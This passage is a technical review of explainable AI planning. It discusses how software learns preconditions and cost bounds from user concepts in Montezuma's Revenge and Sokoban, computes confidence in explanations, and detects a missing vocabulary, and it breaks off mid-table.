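The example has one truck, one package and three locations. In the first recorded plan, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package there and takes it to C. The program infers that driving from A to B requires the truck to be at A and the package to be at B. The package requirement is wrong, and the program drops it after processing a second recorded plan. Until then, the program may miss some valid plans, but it won't produce an invalid one.

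Now suppose someone uses the same model for explanations. The truck is at C, the package is at A, and a user asks why the truck can't make the trip from A to B. Both learned preconditions are false in this state. A program that reports either one might answer that the package is not at B, and the user would wrongly conclude that the truck can't make the trip unless the package is at B.

Later guarantees for safe learning don't remove this problem, because they concern plans rather than individual preconditions. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extended the method to actions with parameters, so that what the program learns about one truck applies to all trucks. They prove that no other safe model that fits the records allows more plans. They also calculate how many records are enough. For a small delivery task, 324 recorded plans give at least a 95 percent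 chance that the learned model can solve all but 5 percent of new problems of the same kind. Such a model can still contain false preconditions if they rarely block a plan. These preconditions are facts that are almost always true, and the precondition search has the most trouble ruling out such facts.

A program can rule out false preconditions quickly when there are few candidates. In 12 domains from the planning competition, Juba and colleagues' program learned the exact model from at most two recorded plans. A package's location is not a candidate for the parametrized action of driving a truck between two places, because the package is not one of the action's parameters. User concepts such as "skull on the left" have no parameters, so the software must consider all of them for every action.

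When actions depend on numbers such as fuel levels, a cautious program can wrongly rule out many more actions that would work. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) reports that the actions learned by two cautious programs were applicable in at most 36 percent of the states tested. A less cautious program did much better on this measure, but its precision in a farming domain was 0.57, so it often allowed actions that don't work.

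The program in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) comes closer to what an explanation needs. It tracks every precondition that fits the evidence, from the most cautious to the most permissive. When an action succeeds, the program loosens the most cautious version by removing any facts that were absent. When an action fails, it tightens the most permissive version, because at least one absent fact must be a precondition. When the two versions match, only one possibility is left, and it must be the true precondition if the evidence contains no errors and the true precondition is a plain list of the available facts.

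This method finds the whole precondition from the five states in the table above, including a part that the simple search ignores because it doesn't bear on the user's question. Only "not on a ladder" and "skull not on the left" hold in all three states where moving left works, so there are no other possible preconditions. Moving left fails on the ladder, where "not on a ladder" is the only one of the two that is false, so it must be a precondition. Moving left also fails next to the skull, where only "skull not on the left" is false, so that must be a precondition too.

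In Aineto and Scala's tests on four planning domains, the permissive model was generally more accurate at first, and the cautious one overtook it after more examples. An explanation program could use both models to separate concepts that must be preconditions from those that only might be.

Actions are harder to learn when their effects depend on circumstances, as when a medicine causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning a useful safe model of such actions can take exponentially many examples, unless the number of facts in a condition is limited in advance. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid some of these cases by counting the character's death as a failure of the action. Otherwise, moving left would count as a success even next to the skull, and the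 character's death would be one of its conditional effects.

Treating death as an effect has an advantage when there is a sword in the game. The precondition for moving left needs an "or", but the condition for dying is a plain list: the skull is on the left and the character has no sword. Jewett and colleagues' program searches for conditions of this kind. It starts with the simplest hypotheses, that an action never has a given effect or always has it, and adds one fact at a time if this might improve the score

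*L*(*h*) = |*C_h*| log α + (FP + FN) log ε

In this formula, |*C_h*| is the number of facts in the condition, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives among its predictions. Both α and ε lie between 0 and 1, so each extra fact and each wrong prediction lowers the score. The program would add "no sword" only after seeing enough cases in which the character survived the skull. A single misread state lowers a hypothesis's score but doesn't eliminate the hypothesis. Jewett and colleagues tested the program for use in planning, on six planning domains and a robot arm, but it could also help an explanation program avoid searching through tens of thousands of compound concepts.

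### Five foils

Sreedharan and colleagues tested their precondition search on four foils from *Montezuma's Revenge* and one from the version of Sokoban-switch where pushing the box with the switch off counts as a failure.

| Foil | Setting | Candidates, with negations | Expected precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right instead of jumping right | *Montezuma's Revenge*, screen 1 | 20 | Not on the rope |
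| Walk left over the edge instead of taking the ladder | *Montezuma's Revenge*, screen 1 | 20 | Not on the left ledge |
| Walk left instead of jumping over the skull | *Montezuma's Revenge*, screen 1 | 20 | Skull not on the left |
| Move down instead of waiting | *Montezuma's Revenge*, screen 4 | 20 | Clear of the crab below |
| Push the box with the switch off | Sokoban-switch | 36 | Switch on |

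The software found the expected precondition in all five cases. For each foil from *Montezuma's Revenge*, that precondition was the only candidate left within 500 samples. In the case with the lowest confidence, the other candidates were gone after about 100 samples. The search allowed for classifier errors and dropped a candidate when its probability fell below 0.01. Half the list is absent in any state, so the search began with 10 candidates on each game screen and 18 in Sokoban-switch. A random guess would have been right about one time in ten on the game screens, so the results are very unlikely to be luck.

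The expected answers depend partly on what the researchers counted as a failure. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they counted any action that left the character in place, such as trying to walk sideways on a ladder, unless the action was a deliberate wait. They also counted any step into the air that was certain to end in a fatal fall. Without this second rule, walking off the ledge would have counted as a success, because the character dies only later, and the search would have had to explain a different action.

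The tests also favored the method in other ways. The researchers made up the foils themselves and chose the concepts for *Montezuma's Revenge* to cover each foil's failure, so the software had to pick the right answer from a short list that contained it. All five preconditions were single concepts or negations, so the tests don't show how well the search would work for a rule like the one about the sword. Allowing clauses of even two concepts would raise the number of candidates from 20 to 200.

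## Showing that an alternative plan costs more

A foil can reach the goal and still be worse than the agent's plan. No precondition is missing in that case, so the software has to explain the difference in cost. Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this by adding an attack action, which the real game doesn't have, to *Montezuma's Revenge*. The user suggests attacking the skull instead of jumping over it. This works, but the attack alone costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

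The agent could report just the total cost of each plan. For readable models, *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes a fuller comparison that lists the actions the two plans share, the actions that the user's question added or removed, and the difference in cost. Users still have to work out which circumstances made the alternative plan expensive.

### A lower bound for each step

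An action's cost can depend on the state, and a complete cost function would give a price for every combination of concepts. Sreedharan and colleagues use a simpler abstract cost function, which gives the least an action can cost in any state where certain concepts hold:

*C*_abs({*c*₁, …, *c_k*}, *a*) = min { *C*′(*X*, *a*) : {*c*₁, …, *c_k*} ⊆ *X* }

Here *C*′ is the symbolic model's cost function, and *X* ranges over the sets of concepts that describe possible states. In the example, *C*_abs({skull on the left}, attack) = 500.

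To refute a foil with the actions *a*₁, …, *a_n*, the software picks a set of concepts *K_i* for each step, all of them true just before that step. The step can't cost less than *C*_abs(*K_i*, *a_i*), so the whole foil can't cost less than the sum of these bounds. If the sum exceeds the cost of the agent's plan, the foil must be more expensive:

*C*(*I*, π_f) ≥ Σ *C*_abs(*K_i*, *a_i*) > *C*(*I*, π)

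Planning programs use similar bounds to guide their searches. *A General Theory of Additive State Space Abstractions* (2011) covers simplifying a problem so that each path costs no more than the corresponding real path, which makes the simplified cost a lower bound on the real cost.

Adding a concept to a set can raise the bound but never lower it, because fewer states meet the stricter description. Small sets are easier to read but give weaker bounds. If costs can't be negative, one step may be enough to show that the alternative plan costs more. For example, the attack's cost of 500 exceeds the original plan's 20, whatever the other steps cost.

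Lower bounds on step costs only help to show that the foil is expensive. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the agent could also use them to describe the steps of its own plan, but "at least 1" doesn't show that a step's cost is low. The agent has to report the actual cost to show that.

### The search for concepts

The software looks for suitable sets with a greedy search, which picks the best set for each step separately:

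```
for limit = 1, 2, 3, ... up to the size of the vocabulary:
    total ← 0
    for each step i of the foil:
        K ← the set of at most "limit" concepts, all true before step i,
            with the highest sampled minimum cost for action i
        total ← total + that minimum cost
    if total > cost of the agent's plan:
        return the sets and their minimum costs
report that the vocabulary is incomplete
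```

The pseudocode in the paper's main text mistakenly carries out each action before reading the concepts. The appendix version reads them from the state before the action, as the definition requires.

Sokoban-switch, for example, has a switch on the floor that turns on when the player steps on it and off at the next visit. A push costs 10 with the switch off, and every other action costs 1. In an invented layout, the switch is off and lies directly above the player. The box is two cells to the player's right, and the target is two cells beyond the box. The user wants to move right and then push right twice. The agent plans to move up onto the switch, right, and down, and then push right twice, for a total cost of 5.

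Each of the two concept columns shows the action's lowest cost in the sampled states where that concept held. These numbers are also invented.

| Step of the foil | Actual cost | "Switch off" | "Wall below" | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Push right | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Push right | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 21 | | | 21 |

"Wall below" gives a bound of 1 for the pushes because the sample includes low-cost pushes along that wall with the switch on. The alternative plan's minimum cost of 21 is more than the agent's cost of 5, so the search stops with one concept per step. The user would receive a message like this: "Pushing the box right while the switch is off costs at least 10. Your plan does this twice and costs at least 21 in total. The agent's plan costs 5."

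Now suppose a push costs 10 only if the switch is off and the player is on a pink cell. Each concept alone would give a bound of 1, for a total of 3, which is not enough. In the second round, which allows pairs, "switch off" and "on a pink cell" together would give a bound of 10.

Sreedharan and colleagues want to use as few concepts as possible, but the greedy search doesn't guarantee this. If one step needs a pair of concepts, the higher limit allows pairs at all the other steps. They acknowledge that the algorithm is not optimal and say it was effective enough for their tests.

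### How long the search takes

The paper gives the worst-case running time as *O*(|ℂ| × |π_f| × ℓ), which is the size of the vocabulary times the number of steps in the foil times the sampling budget. This formula allows for one pass through the samples at each limit and step, but it leaves out the number of concept sets to compare. Half the vocabulary is true in any state, which means 18 concepts in Sokoban-switch and 32 in Sokoban-cell. The number of possible sets for a single step grows quickly:

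| Largest set allowed | Sokoban-switch | Sokoban-cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 concept | 18 | 32 |
| 2 concepts | 171 | 528 |
| 3 concepts | 987 | 5,488 |
| No limit | 262,143 | About 4.3 billion |

So the stated running time holds when the search succeeds with single concepts, but not when it has to try larger sets. In the experiments, the software calculated the minimum costs for all sets of a given size once per action and looked them up afterward. This saves time when a foil contains many pushes, but it doesn't reduce the number of sets.

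To show that a push costs at least 10, the software needs a set of concepts such that every sampled push costing less than 10 lacks at least one of them. Finding the smallest such set is a version of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so an exact method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. The software could instead add one concept at a time, always choosing the one that rules out the most remaining pushes that cost less than 10. This is fast and usually gives a fairly small set.

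### Why the bound can be too high

The software can't check every state, so it uses the lowest cost in its sample. If the classifiers make no mistakes, this number is either correct or too high, because unsampled states can only lower the minimum. The software may therefore wrongly report "costs at least 10" until it happens to sample a state where the cost is lower.

For example, suppose a concept holds in 15 of the sampled pushes, and 10 percent of all pushes with that concept are low-cost. The probability that none of the 15 are low-cost is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent. The search makes this problem worse by choosing the set of concepts with the highest minimum sampled cost, which favors overestimates. Larger sets are especially risky because they match fewer samples, sometimes only the foil's own state.

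Even then, the agent is right that the foil costs more, because it has already run the foil in its own model, but the reason given to the user is wrong. For example, if every sampled push next to a wall happened with the switch off, the software might report that pushing next to a wall costs at least 10. The user would then avoid walls instead of turning on the switch.

Classifier errors can also lower the bound. If the classifier wrongly detects "switch off" during a single low-cost push, the minimum cost for that concept drops from 10 to 1. The Sokoban-switch classifiers were wrong 0.54 percent of the time on average, so if errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in 200 low-cost pushes is about 66 percent. Sreedharan and colleagues account for these errors in the confidence they attach to each bound. They also use this confidence to choose between sets with equally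 high bounds.

### Two tests in Sokoban

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the cost search on one foil in Sokoban-switch and one in Sokoban-cell, with 36 and 64 candidate concepts respectively, with negations. Using a budget of 750 samples, the search found the expected explanation in both games, with average confidence of 0.9996 and 0.998. One caption gives "switch on" as the concept that raises the cost of pushing, but under the game's rules it has to be "switch off".

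Both cases were easy because a push had only two possible costs and a single concept determined which one applied. The bounds also equaled the actual costs, so the tests don't show how well the search works with larger sets of concepts or looser bounds. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that in more complex environments it may not be possible to express costs in high-level concepts. For instance, if fuel use rises steadily with distance, "far from the target" only gives the cost of the shortest trip that counts as far. That may be too low to show that a slightly worse foil costs more than the plan.

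### Splitting the reward into named parts

Reinforcement learning agents usually maximize a reward, and designers often build this reward from several parts. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use the parts to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Their method works with Q-values. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. If the reward is a sum of named types, so is the Q-value:

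*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q_c*(*s*, *a*)

The software compares two actions by subtracting their values type by type. To keep the explanation short, it can show just the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose firing a spacecraft's main engine has advantages of 6 for speed, 5 for distance to the landing pad and 1 for angle, and a disadvantage of 7 for fuel. Speed and distance together outweigh fuel, so the explanation can leave out angle.

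In *Lunar Lander*, a simulated landing task, this method showed that the agents' choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. The penalty for crashing had hardly any influence, even near the landing pad.

The values can mislead if the agent learns each part separately. An earlier method, HRA, did this, and in a small grid world its agent stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the agent's separate estimates implied that if it waited, it could still collect both the treasure and some gold, although its policy never did. Juozapaitis and colleagues' method finds the action with the best total, then updates every part for that action. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table.

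*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) nevertheless uses HRA, and checks that the agent learned a highway driving task about as well as it did without decomposition. Because this check only measures performance, it doesn't show whether the parts describe the agent's policy.

Reward decomposition shows which types of reward a plan loses, while the abstract cost function shows the conditions under which an action costs more. In Sokoban-switch, a separate reward type for pushing would show that the foil loses points on its pushes, but not that the switch is the reason. Reward decomposition also requires the designer to split the reward into meaningful types and the agent to learn from each separately. The cost search works with an existing agent, but it needs concept classifiers and a model to sample from.

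According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 method by Tsuchiya and colleagues trains additional networks to split Q-values by type of state, using types the user lists in advance.

### Comparing expected consequences

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, explain a choice by simulating what it leads to. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user asks why it moves up and then right instead of moving right to the wall and then up. The software turns this question into a policy by adding a bonus for the user's actions to the agent's own values:

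*Q_f*(*s*, *a*) = *Q_t*(*s*, *a*) + *Q_I*(*s*, *a*)

*Q_t* holds the agent's learned values and *Q_I* holds the bonus. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the simulated agent gradually returns to its own policy. The software then runs both policies in a model of the task and translates the results into concepts such as "next to a trap" and outcomes such as "in the forest". It reports what happens under one policy but not the other.

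Such a list doesn't prove that one policy is better. If the agent's route enters the forest once and the user's route enters it five times in similar situations, the forest appears on both lists and is left out of the comparison. The abstract cost function avoids this problem by adding up the cost of every step.

The designer has to supply the concepts and outcomes and label each outcome as good or bad. Sreedharan and colleagues doubt that people can always label individual actions this way, and they note that users may not share the developer's terms. The labels only affect how the software presents an outcome, so needing them is a smaller limitation than needing someone to think of the relevant outcomes in advance. In Sokoban-switch, a designer could add "expensive push" to the list of outcomes, but the explanation would still not connect the expense to the switch.

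Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, developed a way to learn an action's expected outcomes at each future time step, even for actions the agent considers worse. This shows users what consequences to expect and when.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines expected consequences with reward decomposition. A language model rewrites the reward function's code to return each part of the reward separately, and a simulator shows how the parts develop over time. The agent does not need retraining. Users can propose a single action, a different control strategy or a general change such as "more conservative" behavior. In one test, an agent controlled the water levels in connected tanks, and one level briefly moved away from its target before approaching it. The simulation showed that reversing the agent's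 behavior would fix this in one tank but make the same problem worse in another. The tool requires access to the reward code and a simulator, and it was tested only on this tank system.

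## Calculating how likely an explanation is to be true

The precondition search can end with a single candidate that is still wrong. An irrelevant concept may have held by chance in every sampled state where the action worked, or a misread state may have eliminated the true precondition. Users also tend to list concepts they already suspect, and Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from such a list could easily feed confirmation bias. The researchers therefore give each explanation an explanatory confidence, the probability that the learned precondition or cost bound belongs to the exact symbolic model for the chosen region.

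### Updating after each state

Before sampling, the software gives each candidate concept a prior probability *h* of being a precondition. Suppose it then samples a state where the action works, and the concept is present. How much this should raise the probability depends on how likely the sighting was in each of two cases:

- If the concept is a precondition, it must hold in every state where the action works, so the sighting had probability 1.
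- If it is not a precondition, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that it is as common in these states as in the sampled states overall. The sighting then had probability *p*, the concept's base rate.

Bayes' theorem combines the two:

P(precondition | seen) = *h* / (*h* + *p*(1 − *h*))

The result serves as the prior for the next state. Each further sighting multiplies the second term by *p* again, so after *n* sightings without classifier errors it is *p^n*(1 − *h*). With an even prior, *h* = 0.5, the formula simplifies to

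P(precondition | seen *n* times) = 1 / (1 + *p^n*)

Suppose "switch on" holds in 20 percent of all sampled states, and the switch was on in all three successful pushes observed so far. If the concept were irrelevant, it would hold in all three only 0.2³ = 0.8 percent of the time, so the confidence is 1/1.008, or about 0.99.

Now take a concept with a base rate of 0.9995, like the negation of the rarest concept in the *Montezuma's Revenge* samples. After 100 sightings, *p^n* is still 0.95, and the confidence is only about 0.51. An irrelevant concept this common would almost certainly have been present in all 100 states too, so the sightings are hardly evidence at all. The number of sightings needed grows quickly as the base rate approaches 1:

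| Base rate | Sightings for a confidence of 0.9 | Sightings for a confidence of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.794 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 219 | 458 |
| 0.9995 | 4,394 | 9,188 |

When the evidence is this weak, the confidence depends mostly on the prior. A prior of 0.5 is high, because with ten candidates it means expecting five missing preconditions. With a prior of 0.1 for each candidate, "switch on" would still have a confidence of 0.93 after the three pushes, but the very common concept would have about 0.10 instead of 0.51.

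### Allowing for misread states

With perfect classifiers, a single state where the action works without the concept would bring its probability to zero. With imperfect ones, the concept may have been there after all. If the classifier is wrong with probability *e* in both directions, the probability that it reports the concept as absent is

- *e*, if the concept is a precondition, because the reading must then be an error;
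- *p* · *e* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*), if it is not, because the concept may really be absent.

The average error in *Montezuma's Revenge* is *e* = 0.0028, and the "switch on" example has *p* = 0.2. With these values, a negative reading has probability 0.0028 if the concept is a precondition and 0.798 if it is irrelevant, a ratio of 285. After three sightings, one negative reading lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0.30. Two more sightings raise it to 0.91, so confidence in a true precondition can recover after a mistaken reading.

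For the concept with a base rate of 0.9995, the two probabilities are 0.0028 and 0.0033. Most negative readings would be errors in either case, so a single negative reading lowers the confidence only from 0.51 to 0.47. Very common concepts are therefore hard to reject as well as to confirm.

Bayesian updating gives the same result whatever order the observations come in, but the search's result can depend on the order because it permanently drops any concept whose probability falls below 0.01. If the misreading in the "switch on" example comes first, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.0035, and the software discards the true precondition. A single earlier sighting would have prevented this. The software could avoid the problem by waiting for a minimum number of states before dropping any concept.

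The error rates must be measured on states with known labels, and Sreedharan and colleagues used the classifiers' test sets. This works even though a third of the game's test examples were positive, far more than in ordinary play, because the formula uses the rates at which the classifier reports a concept when it is present and when it is absent.

### Confidence in a cost bound

The calculation for costs follows the same pattern. Suppose the claim is that an action costs at least *k* whenever a certain concept holds. If the claim is true, every execution with the concept present must cost at least *k*. If the concept is unrelated to the cost, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that these executions cost at least *k* as often as the action does in general. They estimate that share, *q*, from the samples. With an even prior and *n* matching executions, the confidence is 1 / (1 + *q^n*). For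 example, if 30 percent of all pushes cost at least 10, and six observed pushes with the switch off all do, the confidence is 0.9993.

Classifier errors enter the calculation in much the same way. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that these errors generally matter more for preconditions. With a cost bound, the software can err on the side of caution by deliberately underestimating the observed costs, though it may then need more concepts to show that the foil's cost is too high.

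The formula does not correct for the number of concepts the search compares. Suppose 30 irrelevant concepts each appear in three sampled pushes, and *q* is 0.3. Each concept has a 2.7 percent chance of appearing only in high-cost pushes. If the concepts are independent, the chance that at least one appears only in high-cost pushes is 56 percent, and the formula would give that concept a confidence of 0.97. Lowering each concept's prior or taking more samples would help.

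### Confidence in the tests

The software found the expected explanation for all seven foils, but the confidence it assigned varied widely. It was above 0.99 for the two cost foils in Sokoban and 0.86 for the foil on the fourth screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the character has to wait for a crab. The main text of Sreedharan and colleagues' paper gives the lowest value on the first screen as 0.511, while the appendix gives an average of 0.5044 for that screen's three foils. These figures conflict, because the lowest of three values can't be higher than their average. The difference matters little in practice, since both numbers are close to the 0.5 that an even prior gives without evidence.

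A threshold of 0.6 would have withheld correct explanations on the first screen, including the one about the skull. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the low values on that screen to how common the concepts were. The search could still pick the right concepts because the other candidates were easy to eliminate.

This elimination is evidence too, but the confidence formula ignores it, because it judges each concept separately. At least one concept missing from the failure state must be a precondition if the vocabulary is complete. Suppose the last candidate has a probability of 0.511 and the other nine were each just under 0.01 when the search dropped them. Given that at least one of the ten is a precondition, and treating them as independent, the probability for the last candidate is

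0.511 / (1 − 0.489 × 0.99⁹) ≈ 0.92

So the low confidence mostly reflects doubt about whether the user's list contains the right concept at all.

Failed actions could provide further evidence. The formula uses only states where the action works, and these provide little evidence about a concept that is nearly always present. Jewett and colleagues learn preconditions from failed actions as well. Suppose moving left fails in 20 percent of sampled states overall, but in all three sampled states with the skull on the left. If the skull made no difference, this would happen only 0.8 percent of the time, so the probability that the skull matters would rise from 0.5 to 0.99. Three well-chosen states would provide as much evidence as 9,188 ordinary states where the action works. The three states would have to differ in other respects, though, or something else they share could be causing the failures.

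### How well the assumptions hold

Sreedharan and colleagues checked two of their assumptions in Sokoban, using 10,000 sampling episodes that started from states in the agent's plan. One was that irrelevant concepts are as common where an action works as elsewhere. In Sokoban-switch, the largest difference in frequency was 0.018, for the concept "empty above" when pushing up. The average difference for each type of push was at most 0.005.

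The second assumption was that an irrelevant concept doesn't change how often an action has a high cost. The largest difference was about 0.11 in both versions of the game, and the average difference was between 0.04 and 0.05. In Sokoban-cell, the researchers left out the concepts related to pink cells because these were strongly correlated with the concept that determined the cost. The omitted concepts are also the most likely to violate the assumption.

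The smaller deviation can cause the larger error in confidence. Suppose an irrelevant concept holds in 98 percent of all states, but in 99.8 percent of the states where the action works. After 100 sightings, the formula gives a confidence of 0.88 instead of the correct 0.55. For costs, suppose *q* is 0.41 when the concept is present, instead of the assumed 0.3. After ten expensive executions, the confidence is above 0.999 with either value. Small differences matter most when the base rate is close to 1, as it was for the concepts on the game's first screen.

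Multiplying by *p* for every sighting also assumes the sampled states are independent, but states from the same random walk are often similar. If the three successful pushes in the "switch on" example came from nearly identical states, they would provide little more evidence than one push, and the confidence should be closer to 0.83 than 0.99.

### Concepts that always occur together

The experiments also treated concepts as independent. Sreedharan and colleagues didn't test this assumption because they could see it was false. Many of the concepts users listed were correlated, and some described the same thing.

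In Sokoban-switch, the switch is a green cell that turns pink when it is on, so a user could list both "switch on" and "switch is pink". If each holds in 20 percent of states, three successful pushes give both a confidence of 0.99 as preconditions for pushing a box, even though the color only shows that the switch is on.

The general version of the formula avoids this mistake by replacing the base rate *p* with the probability of seeing the concept given all the other concepts in the state. Whenever the switch is on, "switch is pink" is certain to hold, so this probability is 1 and seeing the concept doesn't change the confidence. The same is true with the two concepts swapped, so both stay at 0.5 however many states the software samples. These values correctly reflect that the samples can't show which of the two matters, but they hide the strong evidence that one of them does. The software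 could instead treat the two concepts as a single candidate and show the user both descriptions.

More samples of the same kind can't separate the two concepts, because every state fits both explanations equally well. An intervention that changes one concept and leaves the other as it is would separate them. If the box moves when the switch is off but painted pink, the color is enough. If the box moves only when the switch is on, whatever the color, its movement depends on the switch being on.

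*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) describes the same problem with a delivery robot. If the robot has only driven from locations painted blue, a program that learns from records of its trips may conclude that the starting point has to be blue. Some programs try to prevent this by removing every fact that no action can change, but that fails if the task also includes an action for painting locations. Verma and Srivastava's program instead chooses a starting state and a sequence of actions for the agent to run in a simulator.

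Verma and Srivastava distinguish hard interventions, which change only one variable, from soft ones, which change others along with it. In Sokoban-switch, stepping on the switch is a soft intervention because it turns the switch on and also changes its color. A hard intervention would require editing the simulator's state directly. This may produce a state that never occurs in the game, for which a learned simulator could give unreliable predictions. Their experiments took starting states from random walks, which would never have produced a pink switch that is off.

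Concept vectors in neural networks can be just as hard to separate. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment on celebrity photos in which "beard" and "necktie" occurred almost only in pictures of men. Steering an image generator toward "necktie" also added facial hair. One proposed remedy is the causal concept effect, which measures how a network's output changes when the concept changes in the input. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* contrasts this with the TCAV score, which only measures an association.

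### When to withhold an explanation

Sreedharan and colleagues leave the confidence threshold to whoever is responsible for the system, but they suggest deriving it from the cost of being wrong. This cost includes the mistakes a user might make because of false information, and the trust lost when the user finds out. Suppose a correct explanation is worth *B*, a wrong one does harm *L*, and saying nothing is worth zero. With confidence *c*, giving the explanation is better than silence if *cB* > (1 − *c*)*L*, or

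*c* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

If a wrong explanation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 0.9. If it does 1.5 times as much, the threshold is 0.6. Someone just curious about a game might accept a threshold of 0.5, which the explanation about the skull would meet. An engineer about to change a robot's safety rules should require a much higher one.

Research on selective classification offers a way to compare thresholds. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on checking scientific claims, measures coverage, the share of questions the software answers, and selective risk, the average loss on those answers. Raising the threshold never increases coverage, but it should reduce the risk. In the four *Montezuma's Revenge* tests, a threshold of 0.6 would have cut coverage to one in four without reducing the risk, because all the answers were correct.

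Instead of withholding an uncertain explanation, the software can collect more samples, or it can tell the user how uncertain it is, as Sreedharan and Kambhampati propose. A user who hears that the skull is the best available guess can still test that guess.

### Calibration and guarantees in later work

The threshold formula only works if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that explanations with a confidence of 0.9 are right about nine times out of ten. Seven foils are far too few to check this. If three explanations each have a 51 percent chance of being right, all three will be right 13 percent of the time, so the results on the first screen fit both the stated confidence and a much higher one. A proper test would need hundreds of foils with known answers, which researchers could generate from hand-written planning models hidden from the explanation software.

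Later work on readable stand-ins for reinforcement learning policies mostly reports averages over many states rather than the probability that a particular explanation is true. *ReShap* (2026) reports fidelity, the percentage of states in which the stand-in and the original policy choose the same action. *ORCAID* (2026), which deals with continuous actions, reports the squared error on test data and how much reward the stand-in earns compared with the original. A stand-in with 95 percent fidelity could still be wrong in every state next to the skull, which is where the user wants an explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* argues that methods that summarize policies through abstract states or landmarks typically have no formal way to evaluate how closely the explanation matches the agent's real decision process.

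Better tools exist for single predictions. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) adds credible intervals to LIME and to SHAP, another method for scoring input features, so that users can see how uncertain each score is and ask for more samples. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest region around an example in which its explanation still meets a quality standard with high probability. A similar method for plans would show the user how far from the first screen the rule about the skull remains true.

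Guarantees exist for sequences of decisions, but they require more access to the agent or its task. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, look for a set of inputs that forces a network to repeat its whole sequence of actions, whatever the values of the other inputs. A verification program proves this for all possible values instead of sampling them. They tested this on a grid world with eight inputs per state and a robot with nine. In the grid world, their best method for finding the smallest such set solved 99.7 percent of cases, in 39 seconds on average, while the simplest approach, which encodes all the steps as one large network, solved 29.8 percent. The explanations consist of coordinates and sensor readings, so they don't solve the vocabulary problem. They show which inputs determine the network's choices, but not why a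 foil would fail.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to explaining why a foil fails. It explains the decisions of a shield, a program that blocks an agent's action if the risk of breaking a safety rule is too high. In its example, a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and a person asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed. A small decision tree shows that the shield blocks this action because the obstacle is less than 5 meters away. A second tree shows that the vehicle would reach position 5, where even braking could not prevent a collision. Users can supply their own concepts for the trees. The risks are calculated exactly, without sampling error, but the calculation requires an explicit model with a probability for every transition. An agent that has only a simulator or a neural network doesn't provide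 such a model, and if someone builds one by hand, the guarantee is only as good as the match between that model and the simulator or network.

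## What happens when the user's vocabulary is insufficient

Confidence values and guarantees don't help much if the user never listed the concept that matters. In that case, Sreedharan and colleagues' software is supposed to report that the vocabulary is incomplete instead of giving an explanation.

### Detecting a missing concept

The precondition search signals that the vocabulary is insufficient when no candidates remain. Suppose a user lists "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "on the lowest level" but forgets the skull. When the character walks left into the skull, it is on the lowest level, off the ladder and without the key. The candidates are the conditions that are false in that state, which are "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "not on the lowest level". A single state past the skull, where all three are still false but the character can walk left, eliminates them all.

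An empty list can mean that a concept is missing, but a classifier may also have misread a state, or the precondition may combine concepts the user did list, as in "skull not on the left or has a sword", while the software tests them one at a time. Comparing whole states helps to tell these cases apart. If the action works in a state with exactly the same concepts as the failure state, no combination of the user's concepts can explain the difference, so either a concept is missing or a classifier is wrong. This happens in the example, where the states on either side of the skull are identical in the user's three concepts. If the software finds no such state, it can try compound concepts before asking the user for help.

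The cost search gives its warning if the bound is still too low after the search has allowed every concept at every step. This will rarely happen, because the search can then describe each step with all the concepts that are true there, and often the only sampled state that fits such a long description is the foil's own. The bound then equals the step's actual cost, and the total equals the foil's actual cost, which is higher than the plan's. So even if the user never mentioned the switch, the search could end with an "explanation" that just describes each state in full. A cap of two or three concepts per step would trigger the warning sooner.

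Sreedharan and colleagues' experiments don't show how well the warnings work, because the vocabulary contained the right answer for all seven foils.

### When the wrong concept survives

The software can also miss the problem. In this invented example, two doors are locked and the only key, which disappears after one use, lies on the left ledge. The user asks why the character doesn't go straight to a door. The user's list includes "left ledge empty" and "next to a locked door", but nothing about holding the key.

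| State | Left ledge empty | Next to a locked door | Holding the key (not on the list) | "Open door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure state: at a door, before getting the key | No | Yes | No | Fails |
| 1: at the first door with the key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Works |
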